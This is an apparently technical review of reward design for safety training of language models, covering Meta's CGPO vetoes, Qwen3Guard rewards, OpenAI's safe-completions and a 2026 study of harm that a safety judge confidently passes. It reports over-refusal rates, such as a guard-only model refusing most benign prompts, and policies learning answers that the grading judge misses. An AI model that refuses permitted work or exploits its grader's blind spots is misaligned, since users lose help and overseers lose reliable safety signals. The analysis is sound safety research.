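$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)}{K},\; 0\right),$$

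where $K$ is a limit that can differ between types of prompt. With $K=2$, an answer that has become 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model keeps half its reward, and one that has become 7.4 times as likely keeps none. This limits missed harm as well. In the lock example, where missed harm started at 6 per cent of answers, a $K$ of 2 would stop its growth at about 44 per cent, however highly the reward model scored it.

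The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, CRPG approaches the best reward possible within the constraints while the probability of a violation falls towards zero. The proof treats every answer that passes the judges as meeting the constraints, so it does not cover harm that the judges miss.

### Discarding violators or pairing them

Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) discards violating answers instead of giving them zero reward, and also discards answers that have moved too far from the reference model. It then trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer that remains, with more weight if its calibrated reward is high. If no answer remains, it uses the baseline answer if that passes the judges, and otherwise skips the prompt. CRRAFT makes violating answers less likely only indirectly, by making the chosen answers more likely.

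The third optimiser, Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization (CODPO), trains on pairs made up of the highest-scoring answer that satisfies the constraints, as the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring answer that violates them, as the rejected one. This choice of rejected answer is questionable. If a prompt produces several violations, CODPO skips the highest-scoring ones, but the violating answers that most need correction are those the reward model overrates.

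### Different judges for harmful and harmless prompts

Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on five types of task. The two that concern refusal and harm had separate rewards and judges:

| | Prompts with harmful intent | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Safety | Helpfulness |
| Judges | Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier | Refusal classifier, plus a factual check on some question sets |

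On prompts with harmful intent, the veto therefore applies to a safety score. A harmful answer that Llama Guard 2 misses earns a high reward only if the safety reward model also scores it highly. Xu and colleagues added Llama Guard 2 because the reward model alone was not accurate enough. For example, when a user asked for little-known things that could kill a person instantly, the reward model gave 0.37 to a plain list and −0.44 to a more careful answer that they considered better. Under the calibration formula, that difference corresponds to a 69 per cent chance that the plain list is better.

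The refusal classifier sees the answer without the prompt, and its training labels mark only whether an answer refuses. It therefore can't distinguish a false refusal from a correct one and depends entirely on prompts being sorted correctly. If a request for poison instructions were sorted into general chat, a correct refusal would get zero reward, and no safety judge would check a harmful answer, which could keep its full helpfulness reward.

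### Fewer refusals, but more violations

The PPO baseline used one reward model, trained on all the preference data together, and no judges. PPO and the CGPO versions started from the same model, which Meta had briefly trained with DPO, and ran for 600 updates. The DPO baseline continued that initial training. To measure safety, Meta trained a classifier similar to Llama Guard and applied it to answers to adversarial prompts. Another classifier counted refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The last two columns show scores on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

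| Training | Safety violations (%) | False refusals (%) | MBPP, no examples (%) | MBPP, four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3 | 16 | 51 | 57 |
| DPO | 2 | 17 | 49 | 60 |
| PPO | 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 62 |
| CGPO with CRPG | 5 | 4 | 63 | 62 |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 2 | 12 | 57 | 58 |
| CGPO with CODPO | 1 | 24 | 51 | 55 |

CRPG had the fewest false refusals and the most violations, while CODPO had the most false refusals and the fewest violations. CRRAFT refused as often as PPO. All three used the same judges, but their false-refusal rates ranged from 4 to 24 per cent, so the refusal veto alone did not determine those rates. Xu and colleagues conclude that CGPO improves quality across all the tasks, but no single version improved on PPO in both safety and refusal.

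The safety differences are also small given that the paper rounds the rates to whole percentages. The false-refusal results may somewhat overstate the performance of every method that used the general-chat prompts. Those prompts included XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which Meta also drew on when it designed its refusal benchmark. PPO used those prompts too, so this overlap would not explain CRPG's lead over PPO.

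To measure the judges' effect, the researchers repeated the CRPG run without them, but compared the two runs only on mathematics and coding. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the fall in false refusals came from the refusal judge, or how Llama Guard 2 affected the violation rate. Comparing CGPO with PPO does not isolate the judges' effect either, because the two also differed in their reward models and optimisers.

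### The coding collapse under PPO

The evidence for the judges is much stronger in coding. PPO's score on MBPP with no examples in the prompt fell from 51 to 0.2 per cent, and its score on HumanEval, another programming test, ended at 0.6 per cent. With four examples, the same policy scored 62 and 66 per cent. It could still write correct programs, so training had probably changed the form of its answers rather than removed the ability. CRPG without judges began a similar decline after about 180 updates, while CRPG with judges kept improving.

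The helpfulness reward model was bad at scoring code. When the prompt asked for a function that recognises perfect cubes, it gave 1.80 to a response that used a long list of numbers, some of them wrong, and 0.96 to one that used a short calculation. The paper presents the calculation as the better answer, but a few tests would have exposed errors in both programs, since the calculation uses a square root instead of a cube root and would reject 27.

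Harm judges have no equivalent of these tests. Llama Guard 2 is a learned classifier with its own blind spot, so the coding result supports vetoes mainly where a judge can check an answer almost exactly.

### Qwen3Guard as the source of both vetoes

The Qwen team used a single model for both vetoes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers that label text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and report whether an answer is a refusal. "Controversial" covers text on which reasonable safety policies differ. The team trained a stricter and a looser classifier on one half of the data, applied them to the other half, and labeled cases "controversial" where the two disagreed. Developers can treat "controversial" text as safe or unsafe, which works like moving a threshold.

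The team used the 4-billion-parameter version to train Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. They compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the classifier labels both the reasoning and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, including when a label is "controversial". A useful answer therefore has no advantage over a safe refusal.

The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a preference model that scores helpfulness. If $h$ is its score, the reward is

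$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe},\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal},\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first matching line applies, so a refusal with unsafe reasoning is capped at −10. A safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 1 gets −5, and an unsafe answer with a score of 4 gets −10. Because the reward is a minimum, neither cap can raise a score. An unsafe answer with a score of −12 stays at −12, which avoids the problem with gating to zero when ordinary scores are negative.

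### Why the penalties have to fit the scale

The limits of −10 and −5 rank harmful answers below refusals, and refusals below other answers, only if the other answers usually score above −5. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not give a range for WorldPM scores in its definition of the reward. If WorldPM gave a polite refusal −12, the refusal would keep that score and rank below an unsafe answer at −10. A safe but clumsy answer at −7 would rank below a typical refusal.

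Penalties can also be too large relative to the helpfulness scores. The team trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which, like GRPO, standardises rewards within a group of answers. Suppose a group contains an unsafe answer, a refusal, a mediocre answer and a good one. If WorldPM gave the last two 0.2 and 0.9, the rewards would be −10, −5, 0.2 and 0.9. The advantages would be −1.48, −0.35, +0.83 and +0.99, so training would hardly distinguish the good answer from the mediocre one. If WorldPM gave them 2 and 9 instead, their advantages would be +0.42 and +1.39, so training would favour the good answer much more clearly under the same penalties.

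### Safety, refusal and general ability

All the training prompts came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, a collection of plain harmful requests and attempts to get around safety training. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and, much as DAPO does, dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 examples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for the direct mode.

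The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. For the main safety results, the team used Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier that also counted refusals. They avoided Qwen3Guard here to reduce the risk of rewarding a model for deceiving its own judge. Only the curves of safety and refusal during training came from Qwen3Guard. All figures below are percentages.

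| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Mathematics (AIME25) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Knowledge (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
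| Reasoning, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward produced a model with a refusal rate of 96.6 per cent. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not split this rate by type of prompt, but if it covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, or 64 per cent. Its scores in mathematics, coding and knowledge changed little in direct mode, so a developer who checked only those tests could have missed the problem.

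The hybrid reward prevented this collapse and improved the chat results in both modes, but the reasoning model lost 4.7 points on the knowledge test.

### When refusing is the right answer

The low overall refusal rate is almost no evidence that the hybrid reward cured over-refusal, which concerns only benign prompts. A rate of 5.3 per cent on 2,210 prompts is about 117 refusals. All of them could have been responses to harmful prompts, or they could have included refusals of more than half of the benign prompts.

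The model rarely refused harmful requests. Even if all 117 refusals were responses to harmful prompts, it answered at least 94 per cent of those prompts in some other way. Many of these answers may have been good. For example, a model asked about breaking into a house can warn about the law or suggest a locksmith. Qwen3-235B judged 86.5 per cent of the hybrid model's direct-mode answers safe, so the model had learned safe responses that did not count as refusals.

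Such a response is hard to give to some requests, and the penalty then works against safety. Suppose a group has two proper refusals, one harmful answer that the classifier catches and one that it misses. WorldPM scores each refusal 0 and the missed answer 2. The next table shows the responses' advantages with and without the refusal veto.

| Answer | Reward without refusal veto | Advantage | Reward with refusal veto | Advantage |
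|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two refusals | 0 | +0.43 | −5 | −0.12 |
| Harmful, caught | −10 | −1.71 | −10 | −1.29 |
| Harmful, missed | 2 | +0.85 | 2 | +1.52 |

With the second veto, training makes the refusals less probable instead of more probable, and only the missed harmful answer becomes more probable. The refusal detector's errors can also affect useful answers. Its precision was 83 per cent on WildGuardTest, one of two test sets, so about one in six of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals.

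Hybrid training narrowed the gap between the two outside judges' figures, but WildGuard then passed most of the answers that the larger judge, Qwen3-235B, considered unsafe. In direct mode, Qwen3-235B considered 52.5 per cent of answers unsafe before training and 13.5 per cent afterwards, while WildGuard's figures were 35.3 and 1.9 per cent. The gap, which is the minimum share of all answers that Qwen3-235B flagged and WildGuard passed, fell from 17.2 to 11.6 percentage points. As a share of the answers that Qwen3-235B flagged, this minimum rose from 33 to 86 per cent. In reasoning mode, it rose from 27 to 84 per cent.

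Those figures resemble concentration but are weak evidence for it, because WildGuard did not supply the reward. Qwen3-235B may also be too strict with answers that discuss a dangerous topic without giving real help, and it isn't fully independent of the reward, since the team used another version of the model to help label Qwen3Guard's training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites the WildGuard figures when it describes safety rising from about 60 to over 97 per cent, but Qwen3-235B still rated about one answer in seven unsafe in direct mode and one in six in reasoning mode.

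### Making the refusal penalty depend on the prompt

A reward can avoid penalising correct refusals if it uses information about the prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also uses Qwen3Guard but separates harmful prompts from merely sensitive ones. On a harmful prompt, any safe answer, including a refusal, earns the full 1.5. On a sensitive prompt, a safe answer earns 0.5 and compliance adds 1.0, so a refusal gets 0.5 and safe help gets 1.5. If the two rewards are added independently, unsafe help with a sensitive prompt gets 1.0, more than a refusal. A gate that removed the compliance reward from unsafe answers would score refusals above unsafe help.

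*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models to ask clarifying questions about text and images. It penalises a refusal only when the input is benign, so the researchers mixed benign examples into the training data. When they gave safety and over-refusal similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so they made the safety weight much larger.

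*AUDITPLAN* (2026) requires the model to write a plan before it answers and rewards a safe answer only if the plan is correct. A safe answer earns 2.0 with a correct plan and −0.5 with a wrong one, so a model that refuses everything without recognising the threat loses reward. An unsafe answer gets −2.0 with a correct plan but 0 with a wrong one. Leaving aside the other terms of the full reward, a model that has misread the request therefore scores higher by answering unsafely than by refusing.

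## OpenAI's safe-completions: helpfulness multiplied by safety

A penalty on refusals works well only if the reward applies it to the right prompts. For GPT-5, the model family it released in August 2025, OpenAI instead used a method called safe-completions, which counts a good refusal as a kind of help. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a graded safety score, and an answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the method and compares it with OpenAI's earlier refusal training.

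Refusal training had made models too sensitive to the wording of a request. OpenAI's researchers asked o3, an earlier reasoning model, for the electrical details of setting off a firework charge from a distance, wording the same request in two ways. The model gave a full specification when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when it began "Tell me how to light". GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the engineering version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

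### Three kinds of answer and a new policy

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on example answers. To make them, it gives a reasoning model each prompt with the safety policy for the relevant category, such as privacy or erotic content, and instructions to consult the policy. The reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, also given the policy, judges the answer, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the remaining prompts and trains the new model on these examples, so the new model has to learn to recall the policy.

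OpenAI had used the same procedure for o1 and o3, but it instructed those models to decide whether to comply or refuse. With safe-completions, the model chooses between three kinds of answer. If the request is harmless, it answers in full. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

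OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all count. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods.

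The user's intent still matters in one case. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

### What the product rewards

During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer to a safety-related prompt, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$). The reward is the soft gate $r = h \cdot s$, and a severe violation gets a safety score of 0. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's underlying goals through relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Unlike Qwen's guard reward, both models take only the prompt and the final answer as input, not the reasoning before it.

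Raising $h$ by 0.1 raises the reward by $0.1s$. Extra helpfulness therefore counts fully in a safe answer, half as much in an answer with $s=0.5$ and not at all in a severe violation. The next table applies the product and two hard gates to the same invented scores. One gate flags answers with a safety score below 0.4, and the other flags those below 0.6.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Gate below 0.4 | Gate below 0.6 |
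|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, severe violation | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer, borderline | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Useful safe redirection | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thin safe redirection | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, the useful redirection scores higher than the borderline answer and the thin redirection scores lower. A safe alternative beats the borderline answer only if its helpfulness exceeds 0.45, the product of the borderline answer's two scores. With the gates, a redirection's quality doesn't affect whether it beats the borderline answer in this example. The borderline answer scores higher than both redirections under the lenient gate and lower than both under the strict gate.

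The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects borderline answers. By the odds formula with $\beta=0.1$, the lenient gate multiplies the odds of the borderline answer against the thin redirection by 148, the strict gate divides them by 55, and the product multiplies them by only 1.65. The product is also less sensitive to small scoring errors. If the safety score of the detailed answer moves from 0.59 to 0.61, its reward rises from 0 to 0.9 under the strict gate, but by only 0.018 under the product.

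Unlike a gate, the product can also reward the policy for making an answer that would pass the gate safer. Suppose the model removes some detail from the borderline answer, which lowers $h$ from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises $s$ from 0.5 to 0.8. The product rises from 0.45 to 0.48, so training favours the change. Under the lenient gate, the reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

But removing the rest of the borderline detail may not increase the reward. Raising $s$ from 0.8 to 1 increases the product only if removing the detail lowers $h$ by less than a fifth. We should therefore expect a policy trained on this reward to drop severe violations more readily than minor ones.

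### Why refusals must count as help

A perfectly safe answer with $h=0$ gets zero reward, the same as bomb-making instructions with $s=0$. Small errors in either score can then give a harmful answer more reward than a safe one. A bare refusal with $h=0.05$ and $s=1$ gets a reward of 0.05, while a harmful answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.1$ gets 0.09. Training therefore favours the harmful answer, even though the safety model gave it a low score.

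OpenAI solves this problem by rewarding indirect helpfulness. A refusal that explains itself and offers a relevant alternative might score 0.4, well above the harmful answer. OpenAI's earlier Rule-Based Rewards didn't need this solution because they could add points directly for a good refusal. Qwen's hybrid reward might treat the same redirection as a refusal and penalise it.

OpenAI intends intermediate safety scores for minor violations, but a learned model might also give an answer 0.5 because it is uncertain whether the content is harmless or very dangerous. Multiplying helpfulness by the score reduces the reward by the same factor for a definite minor violation and a possible catastrophe, although a developer would probably want to penalise the possible catastrophe much more.

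As under a hard gate, a harmful answer that the safety model misses altogether keeps nearly all of its helpfulness reward.

### A sum that works like a product

The flattened rewards in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google, also act like a product when added together, because they are logarithms of probabilities. For each quality, the developer chooses a reference answer that is good enough, such as a standard refusal for harmlessness. If $r_i$ is an answer's score on quality $i$ and $r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference score, then

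$$p_i = \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

is the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference, where $\sigma$ is the same function that Meta used to calibrate its rewards. The combined reward is

$$\ln p_{\mathrm{help}} + \ln p_{\mathrm{harmless}} = \ln\big(p_{\mathrm{help}}\,p_{\mathrm{harmless}}\big).$$

If judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given prompt and answer, this product is the probability that the answer is good enough on both, which is why the sum acts like a logical "and".

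Suppose one answer beats its references 90 per cent of the time on both qualities, while another beats them 45 per cent of the time on one quality and 99 per cent on the other. The sums of their raw scores are equal, so training on the sum would leave the odds between them unchanged. The products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45. With a KL weight of 1, training on the transformed rewards multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the other by 1.8.

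The transformation strongly flattens the reward for answers that are already good. Going from a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference to 99.9 per cent would make an answer about ten times as likely relative to its competitor on the raw scale, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation. This makes sense because a learned reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably.

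OpenAI multiplies the scores without taking the logarithm, and this difference matters most for severe violations. Its reward can't fall below zero, so lowering $s$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 has almost no effect. With the logarithm and a KL weight of 1, every tenfold fall in $p_{\mathrm{harmless}}$ makes the answer ten times less likely relative to the others. The logarithm is therefore a stronger deterrent to harm that the model detects, but it penalises a harmless answer just as heavily if that answer gets a very low score by mistake.

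The Chicago and Google researchers tested the transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Using a larger reward model that had played no part in training, they checked whether answers beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the transformed sum produced more such answers than training on the best weighted sum of raw scores, at every distance from the starting model that they tested. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score and taking the log-sigmoid improved training only when combined.

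In their harmlessness experiments, policies trained on the raw score often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, whatever the question. The transformation made this much less common. Safe-completions could have the same problem, because such advice is safe in almost any context and a reward for indirect help could encourage it. OpenAI asks for relevant alternatives, but that works only if the helpfulness model can recognise stock advice.

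### Safe-completions against refusal training

OpenAI compared safe-completions with refusal training in two pairs of models. It trained the controlled pair with a setup similar to o4-mini's. These two models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for the rest of their training, but one used refusal training and the other safe-completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. These two models also differ in many other ways.

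The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning requests that look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. It also graded each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

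In the controlled pair, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The controlled pair showed one small regression, on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the model trained with safe-completions gave unsafe answers slightly more often. OpenAI's researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe. The safe-completions reward could have caused them, since it rewards partial help where refusal training rewards declining, but the experiment can't confirm this.

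The large rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2, and a useful alternative gets 3. A model that replaces a bare refusal with safety advice or a useful alternative therefore gains at least a point, whether or not the user wanted either.

Human ratings are a better test of whether people found these answers useful. OpenAI recruited reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit topics. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer and didn't see OpenAI's policy.

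| Human rating | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| More helpful answer of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Ties account for the rest of the helpfulness comparisons. The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness improved clearly and safety improved slightly. Answers that reviewers rated plainly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

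Even so, reviewers rated about one answer in ten from the newer models as unsafe or borderline unsafe. They may also have missed some harm, since recognising a dangerous detail in chemistry or computer security can require specialist knowledge.

### Milder failures

OpenAI then had a reasoning model that could not see the policy rate the severity of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, the unsafe answers from the safe-completion model were less severe. We would expect this, because multiplying helpfulness by safety penalises severe violations more than minor ones.

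OpenAI tested the models on biological risks with 620 prompts, some of which were harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe, and safe-completions raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. In the production pair, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so moderate and high-risk answers as a share of all answers must have fallen by more than the two thirds seen in these percentages.

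However, the severity ratings covered only answers that the safety grader had labelled unsafe, so they left out any dangerous answer that it passed. A model that learned to produce harm the grader misses could seem to have both fewer and milder failures. The human reviewers counted fewer plainly unsafe answers, which is some evidence against this, but their prompts covered illicit behaviour in general.

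### How much the multiplication contributed

Even the controlled comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, with three kinds of response instead of two, and those examples alone could have taught it to redirect users. To isolate the effect of multiplying, OpenAI would have had to train more models with the same examples and policy, but with a hard gate or a weighted sum instead.

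OpenAI also doesn't report the reward models' error rates, such as how often the safety model gave high scores to harmful answers or low scores to safe ones during training. The human ratings can't be used to work out these rates, because an unsafe answer from the finished model may be one that the safety model failed to penalise, one that it penalised but training failed to remove, or one that OpenAI's policy allows but the reviewers considered harmful.

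Independent results from *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested models that accept images, are less favourable. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, but its average was only 7.9 per cent. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the family, reached 12.9 per cent, but its results were the least stable when the researchers slightly altered the inputs. Larger models in the test were steadier but still mostly either refused or complied. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which come from ChatGPT traffic and count any answer within policy as safe, but they suggest that safe completion does not transfer easily to other kinds of prompt.

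*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests the problem in the firework example more directly. Its prompts come in sets of three that keep the task roughly the same and change the user's intent from benign to dual-use to malicious, which shows whether a model adjusts its help to the intent. OpenAI's benign and malicious prompts came from a general sample of traffic, so they may differ in topic as well as intent.

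### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, states that every GPT-5 model uses safe-completions. According to the report, the method significantly improved how the faster, non-reasoning model handles violent and non-violent illicit requests, compared with GPT-4o. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the exploitative content to be of low severity. The method may help less with threatening hate speech because a threat often has no safe partial version.

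OpenAI was still using the idea in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups the main safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions" and uses the safe completion rate as their primary measure. This rate measures only whether the model's answers and actions stay within policy, so a bare refusal counts as a safe completion, and OpenAI measures over-refusal separately. The heading and the measure don't establish that Astra's reward still multiplies helpfulness by safety.

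The biology tests show how the balance has shifted between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the figures for the first four models below, and the Astra card gives those for the last. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each have the same results in both cards, although OpenAI renamed the measure from "not unsafe" to "safe" between the two cards.

| Model | Safe on severe requests (%) | Safe on dual-use requests (%) | Benign requests not over-refused (%) |
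|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1 | 95.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8 | 92.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8 | 97.0 | 97.8 |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused 30 per cent of the benign requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost none of them but was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. Astra was much safer than Sol and refused only slightly more benign requests. OpenAI had also changed how it trained models to resist attempts to get around the safeguards, so the table doesn't show what the reward contributed.

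SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a similar change when it tested the safeguarded versions of these models. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of benign requests, down from 99 per cent. The test counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains nothing of substance. A useful and safe partial answer would therefore count as a failure to refuse, even though safe-completions rewards such answers.

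OpenAI has also added stricter limits for riskier settings. Astra can switch to a more cautious mode that limits its help on a wider range of dual-use biology questions. A similar mode for computer security rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows, and OpenAI applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. The same answer can therefore be acceptable for one user but not another, so a safety score based only on the prompt and the answer would not be enough to train both modes.

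## A 2026 experiment on whether harm moves into the blind spot

OpenAI's results could not show whether training had increased the harm that its safety grader missed. Lee and colleagues measured this directly in 23 training runs. Other judges scored the answers that the policy wrote during training, and the researchers counted those that these judges found harmful but the judge used for the reward had confidently rated safe. Missed harm fell when the reward was the judge's probability that an answer was safe, but rose when the researchers turned that probability into a yes-or-no verdict.

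### The judge and its confidence threshold

The main judge was Jev, made by the company TypeSafe. It does not explain its verdicts in writing. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. When a calibrated judge gives answers a 10 per cent chance of harm, about one in ten of them should be harmful. In tests by Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), reported in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev took a median of 0.15 seconds per judgement and cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, while GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much.

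Lee and colleagues used Jev to judge whether an answer "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". By a rule fixed in advance, they set the confidence threshold at the lowest value for which at least 95 per cent of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration answers were correct. This gave 0.93, so Jev confidently passes an answer only if it assigns a probability of harm of at most about 0.07.

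This threshold, which the study calls a gate, determines which answers a second judge could check. It doesn't switch off a reward. Only one of the six reward rules used it during training, and in the other runs it served only to define the blind spot.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

The study tracks two numbers on harmful prompts. Let $N$ be the number of answers to those prompts, $H$ the number of harmful ones, and $M$ the number of harmful ones that the judge confidently passes. Then

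$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{M}{N} = \text{share} \times \frac{H}{N}.$$

The paper calls the share the gate-pass rate and the amount the passed-harm rate. Concentration means that the share rises while the amount falls, and escape means that the amount rises significantly.

The main run on Llama shows the difference. The table converts its rates into counts per 10,000 answers to harmful prompts.

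| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,030 | 300 |
| Confidently passed | 148 | 54 |
| Flagged or uncertain | 882 | 246 |
| Share | 14% | 18% |
| Amount | 1.48% | 0.54% |

Harm that the classifier confidently passed fell by 64 per cent, and the rest fell by 72 per cent. The confidently passed share of the remaining harm therefore rose, which alone would suggest that the policy was moving into the blind spot, even though the amount of harm there fell.

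To test whether a change was significant, the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts and computed a 95 per cent interval. They resampled prompts instead of single answers because the eight answers to one prompt tend to be alike.

Over the first 50 steps, 10.3 per cent of answers were harmful under the probability reward and 17.1 per cent under the yes-or-no reward, even though both runs used the same random seed. The runs had already diverged, so these figures do not measure the untrained model.

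### Two models and six reward rules

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already trained for chat. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 76,800 answers in total. It updated only a small set of added weights. Harmful requests made up 40 per cent of the prompt pool, harmless requests that sound dangerous made up 30 per cent, and general instructions made up the other 30 per cent.

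In the next table, $p_h$ is the judge's probability that an answer is harmful, $p_r$ is the judge's probability that the answer is a refusal, and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 4.

| Rule | Reward on harmful prompts | Reward on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $1-p_h$ | $1-p_r$ |
| Probability with helpfulness | $1-p_h$ | $h/4-p_r$ |
| Binary | 1 if $p_h<0.5$, otherwise 0 | $1-p_r$ |
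| Delegation | $1-p_h$ if confident, otherwise a second judge's verdict | $1-p_r$ |
| Second judge only | The second judge's verdict, 1 or 0 | $1-p_r$ |
| WildGuard | $1-p_h$ from WildGuard | $1-p_r$ from WildGuard |

The second judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. WildGuard is an open safety classifier. Every rule had two runs per model, except the binary and WildGuard rules, which ran only on Llama. Three extra Llama runs used the probability reward with a different learning rate, and two of them also used a stronger KL penalty.

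The experiment used two reference judges to classify answers as harmful or safe, and neither affected the reward. The primary judge was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The Qwen team had used a smaller version as a reward. Only answers this judge labeled "unsafe" counted as harmful, while those it labeled "controversial" counted as safe. The other judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

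### Errors before training

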